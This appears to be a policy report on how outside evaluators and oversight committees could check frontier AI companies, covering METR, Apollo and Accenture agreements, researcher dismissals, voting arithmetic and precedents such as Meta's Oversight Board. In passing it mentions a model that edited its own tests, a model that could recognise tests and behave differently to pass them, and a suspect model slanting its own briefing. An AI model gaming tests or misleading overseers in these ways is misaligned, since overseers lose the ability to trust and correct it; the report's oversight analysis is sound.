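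Suppose an outside evaluator was already working at the company in the opening example when the researcher found the edited tests. The evaluator would first ask for a frozen copy of the model and the raw logs, so that retraining couldn't destroy the evidence. They would then search the logs for other edited tests and check whether training had rewarded such edits. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, METR investigates incidents by reading transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that may have encouraged the behaviour.

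The interviews would include the researcher who found the edits, the manager who wants to restart and whoever runs the monitors. The evaluator would also compare what the company was doing with what it had promised in its safety framework. An evaluator who already knew the systems might finish this work in the nine days before the next training run.

Outside evaluators who only visit a company probably couldn't check these decisions. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face breach, they planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, spread over three visits. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data.

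Finally, the evaluator would report its finding. Staff should see a draft so they can correct mistakes, and the chief executive and the board's safety committee should have the finding before anyone decides. The public could read a version without trade secrets. Reporting is the least settled stage. Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

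A company can let outside evaluators see its evidence but not publish their findings, or let them do both but not stop the research. Evaluators who can't publish are in effect consultants, because nobody outside can tell whether the company acted on their advice. If evaluators can publish but see only the records the company selects, they may end up vouching for it on partial evidence.

Publishing an outside assessment can matter even when nobody is required to act on it. When METR released its assessment of Anthropic on 5 November, its researcher Ajeya Cotra wrote that the company seemed to have crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", as thezvi reports. Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. METR's report may not have influenced that statement, but investors could compare it with an outsider's view.

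### What the companies promised

Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators on 12 September, without waiting for its rivals, and asked governments to require the same of other frontier companies. Altman said the same day that OpenAI would follow and promised evaluators "employee-like access".

The White House obtained a weaker promise from more companies. On 29 September, President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether they follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices, according to WAMC's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The accord also covers internal controls and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump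 says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026).

The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. It also doesn't specify how auditors should conduct reviews. OpenAI and Anthropic already had board committees for safety, so that part of the accord required little change from them. A company could probably satisfy the accord with a friendly auditor and a committee of its own directors.

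### Accenture and the open letter

Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator on 18 September. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, would test models and their safeguards and assess the models' alignment. Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work.

Anthropic and Accenture had already formed a joint business group around Claude in December 2025, and Anthropic (2025) announced that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on it. Accenture's consultants help other businesses adopt Claude, so a finding that delayed a new Claude model could reduce Accenture's sales. WAMC notes that the companies' press releases didn't address the possible conflict of interest.

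More than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter on the day of the announcement, asking for evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, their minimum conditions were that frontier companies not own or govern an evaluator or have other significant business with it, and that no payment depend on what the evaluator finds. The letter also asked for evaluators to have broad access, control over findings and protection from retaliation. It had over 200 signatures by mid-October.

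Accenture appears to fail the condition about other business. Anthropic also pays Accenture directly for the evaluations, but the letter permits this as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. Anthropic said that in the long term the funding should come from pooled or government sources. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation* reports that the arrangement is not exclusive, so other evaluators can check the same models.

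### Who decides what evaluators publish?

Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But as late as 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, two people told Reuters anonymously. The companies worried that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

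Both companies disputed at least part of this account. Anthropic said the account left out some of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods and conclusions, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was asking only to redact confidential information, not to approve full reports, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions.

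On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, though it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted text. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks.

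Companies once required METR to submit some evaluation reports for their approval. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that the participating companies had no right to approve it, which was a considerable improvement. But it also says that METR didn't design the exercise to provide "robust accountability". Anthropic could still review and edit METR's recent summary on Claude Opus 5.5, though METR approved the final version.

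Redactions can still remove much of an evaluator's report. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic admitted of METR's November report that "we redacted a lot". He said the details were commercially sensitive and could also show other developers how to speed up their research, which would increase the danger. The second reason is serious, and no evaluator should publish instructions for faster automated research. But when the same redaction protects both the public and the company's profits, someone other than the company should judge whether it is necessary. A columnist in Financial Express suggests leaving that decision to an independent reviewer with security expertise, while keeping the evaluator's conclusion and any disagreement on record.

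METR did that November assessment separately from the embedded programme, so the report doesn't show how Anthropic will treat an unwelcome finding under the new terms.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI described the agreements as the first phase of its embedded assessments and said they would support its commitments under the White House accord. As thezvi points out, OpenAI didn't mention Altman's pledge.

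Apollo has the most detailed agreement. Six of its staff will work within OpenAI for four months and examine whether models could secretly work against the company. They will look for evidence on four claims: that training didn't reward subversion, that demanding tests don't elicit it, that no model has attempted subversion during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The third claim bears directly on automated research because it concerns what models do while working for the company.

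But OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, and it selects the staff whom Apollo may interview. If another employee approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish something it learned from staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal publicly, which gives OpenAI some reason to cooperate. Under these rules, the researcher in the opening example could not approach an assessor and describe the edited tests before OpenAI was involved.

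| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| **METR at Anthropic** | Risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, privileged material or model architecture; narrow redactions |
| **Faculty (Accenture) at Anthropic** | Models, alignment and safeguards | Commercial ties; details of access and reporting still open in October |
| **SecureBio at Anthropic** | Chemical and biological part of the August risk report | Anthropic must approve publication |
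| **Apollo at OpenAI** | Covert subversion by models | Four months; OpenAI selects the interviewees |
| **METR at OpenAI** | Misaligned behaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | One run; a second assessment awaits agreement on its scope |
| **Transluce at OpenAI** | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
| **Goodfire at OpenAI** | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

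OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's task is narrower than the alignment assessment METR had proposed in October. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a company shouldn't have the final say over much of what outsiders investigate. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack and only two seem able to talk to employees. She said interviews matter because employees "help you find your blind spots".

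OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessment and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Their access is limited but useful, since it includes unreleased models, training data and records of suspicious behaviour. Transluce expects to return for about eight weeks in early 2027 to study, among other things, how test results affect release decisions.

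Still, these agreements don't meet Altman's promise, because an employee works at a company indefinitely, reads its Slack and talks to nearby colleagues. A more important gap, which thezvi identifies, is that none of the four assessments is mainly intended to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Nobody in the November programme is clearly responsible for checking OpenAI's next restart.

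Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes close to what Amodei promised, at least on paper. Its main weakness is that it depends on six people and on Anthropic's continued consent.

ITPro reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI the week of the company's announcement, alleging about 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The state can demand records through the court, whereas an invited assessor has to rely on its contract for access.

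### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators need employees who will talk to them. Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety and alignment. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the company accused them of giving confidential information to an outside safety organisation.

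Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. He said the company told him, only orally, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. He said it never told him which messages it meant. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni said OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies doing.

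Both think these reasons were a pretext. Korbak believes OpenAI fired him for warning, over several months, that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Wang wrote that employees who raise concerns or work closely with outside groups now know they "could be next", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures, and that it didn't dismiss anyone for raising safety concerns. It also says the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation, but it hasn't said publicly what else the three did. Balesni invited the company to put its specific concerns in writing.

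Nobody outside OpenAI can tell from the public evidence whether it found a real breach that it can't describe without exposing more secrets, or used a breach as an excuse to remove three critics. Some breach would not be surprising, since the staff exchanged sensitive information with outsiders every week and constantly had to judge what to share.

Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to drop METR. That hasn't happened, and OpenAI signed a narrow agreement with METR six weeks later. The damage to staff candour is harder to reverse. An employee who sees three colleagues lose their jobs, with no clear account of what they did, will probably tell an assessor less. The three researchers asked OpenAI's safety leadership in writing to keep working with outside researchers and to support open discussion with them, and OpenAI said it agreed. It could show this by publishing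 rules on what staff may tell assessors and by letting an independent person review any dismissal that involves contact with an assessor.

### Evaluators depend on the companies

Few people work on outside evaluation. According to METR, one of its employees and one from Redwood spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's monitoring system for the review that found new vulnerabilities. In the Hugging Face case, three researchers investigated the activity of about 1,200 agents. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's.

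METR is funded by donations, including about $17 million pledged in 2024 through the Audacious Project, a philanthropic programme. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* explains that METR accepts no payment for its evaluations or for its Hugging Face review, but does accept free access to models and the computing use that comes with it. METR has disclosed that this access gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. David Sacks and other critics also question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

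Companies may influence evaluators more through access than through money. METR and Redwood stood by their findings on Hugging Face and said that, apart from redacted non-public information, they had removed nothing important to their conclusions at OpenAI's request. But OpenAI didn't have to threaten them to affect their decisions about drafting and redaction, which they acknowledged were influenced by a worry about deterring companies from inviting evaluators after serious incidents.

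Companies also control how much time evaluators have. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed to examine OpenAI's Astra model in five business days and got four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project told the US broadcaster NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

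Enron is the usual cautionary example of such dependence. The American energy company collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debts and inflating its profits. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. Enron had paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing in 2000 and another $27 million for consulting and other work, and Andersen risked losing both streams of income if it refused to sign. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) says Andersen looked away rather than upset a valuable client.

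This pressure can affect individual employees even at a company as large as Accenture, which has revenue of around $70 billion a year and could easily survive losing Anthropic. Enron's fees were also well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but Enron was a huge account for the partners in Houston, and they felt the pressure. At Accenture, the concern is employees whose bonuses and promotions depend on the Claude business, so the company should at least keep them away from the evaluators.

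AI evaluators have less power over the companies they review than financial auditors do. A listed company needs an auditor's opinion on its accounts, so Andersen could have caused Enron serious trouble by refusing to give one, but an AI company can carry on if METR refuses to endorse its risk report.

### Other ways to pay and appoint evaluators

Koivula and Tlaie propose that frontier companies each pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, about $10 million to $50 million at 2025 levels, into a pooled fund run by an independent nonprofit. The fund, rather than the companies, would choose and pay the evaluators. It would also set standards for them, rotate those who work with a single company, and give them a protected way to report interference.

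The rate now looks low. It would raise about $35 million if applied to the $70.7 billion in computing and other commitments that Anthropic has to pay in the year to September 2027, while Anthropic's planned investment alongside Accenture is about $200 million a year. Rotation also has a drawback, because an embedded evaluator may need months to learn a company's systems and would then have to leave.

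A company that disliked a finding could also stop contributing to a voluntary fund. A levy set by law would prevent this. After Enron, Congress created a board to oversee the auditors of listed companies and funded it through compulsory fees on those companies. Congress also banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. A similar ban would rule out Accenture's current position at Anthropic.

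If public officials appointed the evaluators, the company could no longer choose a lenient one or end the arrangement after a bad report. But officials may lack the expertise to choose well, or may favour evaluators who share the government's view of AI. An administration that wants faster development could appoint people who rarely object. Illinois's compulsory audits are a compromise, since the auditor must be independent but the developer still hires it.

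All three remedies deal mainly with how evaluators are paid and chosen. METR already takes no fees but still depends on the companies for access. An evaluator would also need a legal right to see records and question staff, with penalties for companies that refused. If only one of these reforms were possible, a right of access would probably do more than a fund.

### Should an evaluator be able to stop a restart?

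Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks, but those supervisors belong to public authorities that can give banks orders. Even that power isn't always enough. The Federal Reserve concluded in 2023 that its supervisors had found weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it failed but hadn't done enough to make the bank fix them quickly.

Anthropic said in September that it would keep training and releasing frontier models while it worked with evaluators. Amodei had described a different division of work in a June essay, in which qualified third parties would run mandatory tests and a government agency could block a dangerous model, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

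Companies could also give an evaluator binding power by contract. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI, describes an arrangement in which several developers use the same auditor and agree to pause if any model fails a set of tests. They resume only after meeting safety thresholds. This would reduce each developer's fear of falling behind, because a failed test would stop its rivals too. But the auditor's mistakes would do more harm, because they could affect every developer in the agreement. A model that recognised the tests could also change its behaviour to pass them.

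There are good reasons to be cautious about giving a group like METR a veto. Its staff are experts, but nobody elected them, and they disagreed among themselves about how to interpret Anthropic's data. Employees might also speak less freely to an evaluator who could shut down their project. And a company that expected an evaluator to use a veto would be more likely to choose a compliant one or invite none.

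Giving evaluators a smaller power would avoid much of this. If an evaluator objected to a restart, the company would have to send the objection to its board, wait a fixed number of days and answer in writing before it resumed. In the opening example, the board could still let the training run begin, but it would have to explain why it thought the edited tests no longer mattered, and the evaluator could publish the answer.

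## Would a broader committee decide better?

An evaluator's objection achieves little if it goes to a board whose members all want to restart. A broader committee might decide better, but only if the added members have knowledge or interests that the insiders lack, and if the company can't ignore or replace them. Adding members also slows the decision and raises the risk of a leak. In the opening example, the committee would have nine days to decide whether the model that edited its tests may keep running experiments.

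### Who could sit on it

Independent directors are the easiest to involve, since a board can already give orders to the chief executive and directors are used to keeping secrets. But they work part-time, few of them could read the logs themselves, and most of what they hear about a model comes from the executives who want to use it.

Safety staff know far more about the fault and could meet the same afternoon. But they are not independent, because they own shares in the company and it can dismiss them, as OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests a partial remedy based on the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where a three-person panel reviews an employee's technical objection. Ideally, none of the three belongs to the employee's chain of command. In an AI project, a surrogate could also argue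 the case to keep the objector anonymous, though colleagues on a small team might guess who it was.

Outside scientists could bring similar knowledge without owning shares in the company, but the decision may depend on which scientists are chosen. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic concepts about catastrophic risk, and those who knew the concepts tended to see more danger. A committee of eminent machine-learning professors might therefore be less worried than a committee of specialists in AI catastrophe before either had seen any evidence.

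A committee of insiders has a bias too. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, point out that people who think a project is a bad idea often never acquire the ability to carry it out, so a vote among those who can leaves out many of the doubters. This probably happens at AI companies, because some researchers who consider frontier AI too dangerous refuse to work there or leave. There may be no neutral way to choose the experts, but a company could at least publish how it chose them and include people who disagreed before the incident.

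Public officials answer to elected governments, which gives them a better claim to accept risks on the public's behalf. They may also have intelligence about rivals, which would be valuable because the argument for continuing often depends on how close a rival is, and the committee would otherwise rely on the executives' estimate. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, several Manhattan Project scientists later concluded that exaggerated fears of German and Soviet progress had made the work on the atomic bomb less cautious. Officials can exaggerate too, so Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that a separate body track foreign rivals, away from the teams building the AI. Adding officials would also cause delays for clearances and approvals, and a government could choose compliant members just as it could choose compliant evaluators.

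Secrecy is a weak objection to a small committee, though a much stronger one to a panel of sixty citizens. Anthropic already shows its full Risk Report to at least 200 employees, so five vetted outsiders would add little to the chance of a leak.

### What could citizens decide?

Citizens chosen by lot have no shares or career in the company, and they resemble the people who would bear most of the harm. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a case where two of the three agents who could each carry out a project favour it, but almost all of the millions of people it would affect are opposed. They say it might be morally better to count everyone's votes, but leave the question open.

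In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that decisions about deploying the most powerful systems "must have strong public oversight", but admitted that they didn't yet know how to design it. OpenAI then gave ten teams $100,000 each to try out democratic methods for setting rules for AI.

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about a thousand Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Anthropic then trained a small model on the results. The public's principles overlapped with Anthropic's by roughly half, which suggests that the company could not have guessed them all. But the participants voted online on short statements and didn't judge evidence about a particular model.

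Two British citizens' juries in 2019 came closer to that kind of judgement. Each had 18 members, who spent five days hearing from experts and considering when an AI system should have to explain its decisions, even if that made it less accurate. For diagnosing strokes and matching kidney donors, the jurors generally preferred accuracy. In hiring and criminal justice, they gave explanations at least as much weight as accuracy. Ordinary people can evidently learn enough in five days to judge a technical trade-off case by case. Neither the juries nor Anthropic's experiment tested whether citizens could judge secret and ambiguous evidence under a deadline.

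Deciding whether to restart a model involves estimating how likely it is to do serious harm and judging how much risk is acceptable. Experts are better at estimating the risk, but they have no special authority to decide how much is acceptable. In the earlier example about conflicts of interest, the insiders' limit on risk was 20% and society's was 1%. A citizens' panel could spend several months choosing a limit, in public and without seeing any company secrets, and the committee would then apply it to each model.

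Hastings-Woodhouse would divide the work in a similar way, with one team that only estimates risk and a board that decides what to do about it. The two jobs would be harder to separate in practice, because nobody can measure a 1% chance of catastrophe precisely, and a committee that wanted to continue could persuade itself that the risk was 0.9%. Under the citizens' limit, the committee would still have to state a number that others could challenge.

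### How many objections should stop a restart?

Suppose the committee has five members who judge independently. Each objects to a dangerous system 70% of the time and wrongly objects to a safe one 20% of the time. If three objections are needed to stop a restart, the committee stops a dangerous system when three, four or five members object. The chance of exactly three objections is

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 31%,

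because there are ten ways to choose three members out of five. The chances of four and five objections are 36% and 17%, which makes 84% in total. The same calculation with 20% in place of 70% shows how often the committee stops a safe system.

| Objections needed to stop | Dangerous systems stopped | Safe systems stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nearly 100% | 67% |
| 2 | 97% | 26% |
| 3 | 84% | 6% |
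| 4 | 53% | 0.7% |

With a simple majority, the committee does better than any one member on both counts. The term "supermajority" is ambiguous, because it could mean that four of the five members must approve a restart or that four must vote to stop. Under the first rule, two objections block a restart, and the committee catches 97% of dangerous systems. Under the second, it misses nearly half of them, yet a company could still truthfully say it requires a supermajority.

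The best rule depends on how common dangerous systems are and how harmful each kind of mistake is. Suppose 10 out of every 100 suspect systems are dangerous. If the committee needs two objections instead of three to stop a restart, it catches about 1.3 more dangerous systems and stops about 18 more safe ones. The two-objection rule is then worth having if missing one dangerous system is worse than 14 needless pauses. Letting a single member stop a restart makes sense only if missing one is worse than about 130 extra pauses.

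If the danger is a misaligned model training its successor, even 130 short pauses might be acceptable. But a committee that stopped two out of three safe restarts would quickly lose the company's trust. It seems sensible to let two objections block a step that is hard to undo, and to decide other steps by simple majority.

All these figures assume that the members make mistakes independently. If they all read the same briefing and take it at face value, they will tend to vote alike. If they always vote alike, the committee catches 70% of dangerous systems and stops 20% of safe ones under every rule in the table, the same as a single member would, and the four extra members only add delay.

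In a less extreme and more realistic case, the briefing leaves out the decisive evidence for one dangerous system in four, perhaps because the suspect model wrote the summary. Nobody on the committee can detect those systems, so it can catch at most 75% of the dangerous ones, even with fifty members and a rule that one objection is enough. Choosing members with varied backgrounds doesn't fix this if all the evidence comes from one source. In *AI 2027*, the new evidence against Agent-4 came from researchers who questioned different copies separately.

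A real committee could have one member read a sample of raw logs, another interview the staff and a third commission a new test. Each could write down a provisional vote before hearing from the others. They should then discuss the case, since one member may have found something that changes everyone's mind. The early votes would show whether the discussion had added evidence or only pressure to agree.

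### When one person can act alone

A committee's voting rule matters only if its members can't act without one another. Bostrom and colleagues study what happens when several people can each carry out a project alone. These people all want what is best for everyone, but they make different errors in estimating the project's value. If the project is harmful, it goes ahead as soon as one person overestimates its value badly enough, so the most optimistic person effectively decides. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse.

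If each person has a chance p of wrongly thinking that the project is worthwhile, the chance that at least one of N people does so is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose restarting a model would be harmful, and each executive has a 16% chance of misjudging it. (This is the chance if their errors follow a bell curve and the true value is one standard deviation below zero.) If one executive can restart it, the risk of a mistaken restart is 16%. If any of four can, the risk is about 50%, and with five it is 58%. If the five hold a majority vote and accept the result, the risk falls to about 3%, even if none of them becomes wiser or less selfish.

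Bostrom and colleagues first consider sharing evidence, though people who have seen the same facts may still disagree. A person who can't consult the others should ask what it would mean to be the only one in favour. If four equally informed colleagues would refuse to restart, the one who favours restarting has probably made an error and should demand stronger evidence before acting. The simplest remedy is to give the decision to the group, or even to one arbitrary member, such as the tallest. That member may be wrong, but the decision no longer automatically goes to whoever is most optimistic.

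The same arithmetic applies when any one committee member can block a project. The most pessimistic member then decides, which is why a single-objection rule stops so many safe systems in the table.

Bostrom and colleagues concede the awkward objection that history contains many mavericks whose contemporaries would have voted against them. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with access presumably opposed a leak. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember successful mavericks better than failed ones, and that a wider electorate might have supported Ellsberg. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply to their paper, emphasizes the concession.

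The objection is a good reason to protect employees who speak up. It is a weaker defence of an executive who restarts a suspect model alone, because society can often recover from a maverick's mistake but may not recover from a misaligned successor. A committee inside one company also can't solve the unilateralist's curse among several companies. If five developers are considering the same dangerous step and four of their committees refuse, the fifth company can still take it.

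### Two designs for an AI company or project

Hastings-Woodhouse wrote the more detailed design for a hypothetical US government project to build AI as capable as humans, without endorsing such a project. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run by going to a designated senior colleague, who would have to carry out the halt. This role would rotate, and whoever held it would stay away from the model in case it had learned to manipulate people.

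This could have helped OpenAI's staff when their automatic stop failed on 20 September, because they would at least have known whom to call.

Giving everyone this power would produce many false alarms. If 200 people each had a 1% chance of wrongly halting a safe run, the chance of at least one needless halt would be 87%. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore makes the first halt short and requires more senior approval to extend it. The staff member who called the halt might have to justify it to the risk and compliance teams within an hour. If the teams found the threat credible, the case would go to the board and a senior government official within several more hours. The board would make the final decision on whether to resume.

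Toyota uses the same idea on its production lines. A worker who sees a defect can pull a cord that stops the line, and the company accepts frequent short stops to avoid building faulty cars. AI companies have more reason than Toyota to worry about sabotage by someone who wants a rival to win. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts this risk because a dangerous model might leave very little time to act, but also offers a weaker version in which staff request a halt and the risk team must review the request quickly.

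Restarting would be deliberately harder than stopping. The technical team would have to present a safety case, and a supermajority of the board would have to approve it. The board would hold similar votes before pretraining, after pretraining, before internal deployment, and before giving a model more access or computing power. It could permit some research uses and forbid others. A simple majority would be enough for reversible decisions, such as a change in reporting requirements.

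The board would also approve a plan for automated research, including a hard limit on how much AI could speed up the work. Hastings-Woodhouse reasons that research moving 30 times as fast could need 30 times as many hours of human review. Such a limit would help a committee keep up with the research it oversees. However, METR's experience at Anthropic suggests people would argue about how to measure the speed-up.

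Congress would give the board its powers by law, and its members would be civilian technical experts. One model is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has at most five members. The president nominates them, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party. That board can only make recommendations, whereas the one Hastings-Woodhouse wants could forbid a training run. A private company could copy the cord, the safety case and the voting rule immediately, but it would have more trouble copying the legal protection against an executive who wanted to change the board.

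Hastings-Woodhouse admits that the science may not yet support a convincing safety case for very advanced models, so a board that followed the rules strictly would probably have to order long pauses. A single government project could bear these pauses more easily than a company whose rival is three months behind.

Stix and colleagues proposed two bodies for companies as they exist now. A team of technical and governance staff would test each new model before internal use, set restrictions and write a report. A separate board would then decide whether staff could use the model inside the company and, if so, which staff and for what. The board could order more tests, consult outside experts, inspect records of use and tell selected officials what it had found.

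The company would appoint independent experts to the board. Government officials could replace them later, as models became a national security concern. The board would decide before the model started work, whereas Anthropic's directors usually learn of a decision afterwards.

The design has two weak points. First, the staff team writes the main briefing, so five independent experts could share the team's blind spots unless they often used their power to order other tests. Second, the company creates the board. Stix and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that an outside board can fail if others have the authority to disband or overrule it, and they cite the events at OpenAI as evidence.

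### What happened to Meta's Oversight Board

Meta has already tried appointing outsiders who can overrule it, launching its Oversight Board in 2019 to judge disputes over posts on Facebook and Instagram. In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, Board members Yoshino and Lemos (2026) recommend irrevocable funding, fixed terms, removal of members only for cause, members from around the world, and published reasons for every decision. They also recommend that the committee judge the company by standards the company can't change whenever they become inconvenient, and that the company have to reply publicly even to non-binding advice.

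The Board has power over individual posts. In September 2026 it ordered Meta to remove two AI-generated videos that targeted women, and Meta agreed to comply within seven days, according to The Standard's *Oversight Board blasts 'inadequate' Meta safeguards for AI deepfakes*. The Board's policy advice does not bind Meta. Yoshino and Lemos report that Meta has fully or partly adopted about 75% of more than 300 recommendations, but this figure comes from the Board, which counts small and large changes equally. Meta has declined many of the Board's recent recommendations on labelling AI content, according to Engadget's *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'*.

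Meta made its biggest recent change without asking the Oversight Board. In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg ended professional fact-checking in the United States and relaxed the rules on hateful speech. Michael McConnell, one of the Board's chairs, said the change to those rules "came as a surprise to us" (Hetzner, 2025, *Meta’s oversight board blindsided by Mark Zuckerberg’s decision to relax hate speech restrictions*).

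Meta later consulted the Board about replacing fact-checkers with notes written by users, but asked only what to consider when deciding whether to leave any country out of the scheme's expansion beyond the United States, according to Full Fact's *Meta Oversight Board thinks Community Notes are inadequate as a standalone solution*. The Board warned in March 2026 that the notes might not work well as the main defence against misinformation. It did not assess Meta's decision to replace fact-checkers in the United States, according to MLex's *Meta warned that community notes may fall short in tackling misinformation* (2026).

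An AI company could do something similar if its committee had binding power over each restart but only advised on the safety policy. If the committee refused to approve a suspect model's restart, the company could redefine which models needed approval, much as Anthropic rewrote its pledge to pause. A committee therefore needs a veto over changes to its powers and to the rules it applies. Otherwise, it may lose its power over individual cases.

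Funding has been another weakness. In April 2026, Tech Brew's *Meta may cut the cord on its “supreme court”* described negotiations that might have ended Meta's funding and left the Board to find its own. The following month, the Board secured $13 million to continue through 2028, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*. There is no evidence that it softened a decision to get the money, and it kept criticising Meta afterwards. But members who know their funding will run out may wonder which decisions would stop Meta from renewing it.

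The Board's members also have an interest in recommending bodies like theirs. Bell (2026) reported in *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* that the Board is trying to extend its influence beyond Meta. In October it published an open letter to AI developers, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (Oversight Board, 2026). According to Quartz, working for other companies would require changes to the Board's legal documents, and Meta may not agree to them. The members' advice on funding and tenure is still convincing, because the Board's own troubles support it. The Board's experience is weaker evidence about technical judgement or speed. It normally has about 90 days to decide an ordinary case, ten times as long as the committee in the opening example would have.

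### Why drug companies listen to advisers

Clinical trials offer a more encouraging precedent. Many large trials have a data monitoring committee, usually a few doctors and at least one statistician with no stake in the result. During the trial, the committee compares patients taking the drug with those who are not, and it can recommend that the trial continue, change or stop. The company or institute running the trial usually appoints and pays the members, and it makes the final decision.

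In December 2006 one of these committees advised Pfizer to stop a trial of torcetrapib, a heart drug on which the company had spent about $800 million. Among the trial's roughly 15,000 patients, 82 taking the drug with a standard treatment had died, compared with 51 on the standard treatment alone. The committee could only give advice, but Pfizer stopped the trial and abandoned the drug almost at once.

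Part of the explanation is that in a well-run trial, the committee sees the results for each group and the company's managers don't, so the managers can't tone down bad news before it reaches the committee. An AI company could copy this by sending the raw records of its research models to the committee before its managers see them.

Trial committees also work with limits set in advance. In 2002 the committee for a large US trial of hormone therapy recommended stopping one part after about five years instead of the planned eight and a half, because cases of breast cancer had crossed a limit in the trial's plan and the overall harms appeared to exceed the benefits. The limits guard against false alarms too. A committee that checks a harmless drug five times, with the usual 5% test each time, has about a 14% chance of seeing an apparent effect at least once. Statisticians therefore require stronger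 evidence at each check. An AI committee that examined every new model would face the same problem and should expect some false alarms.

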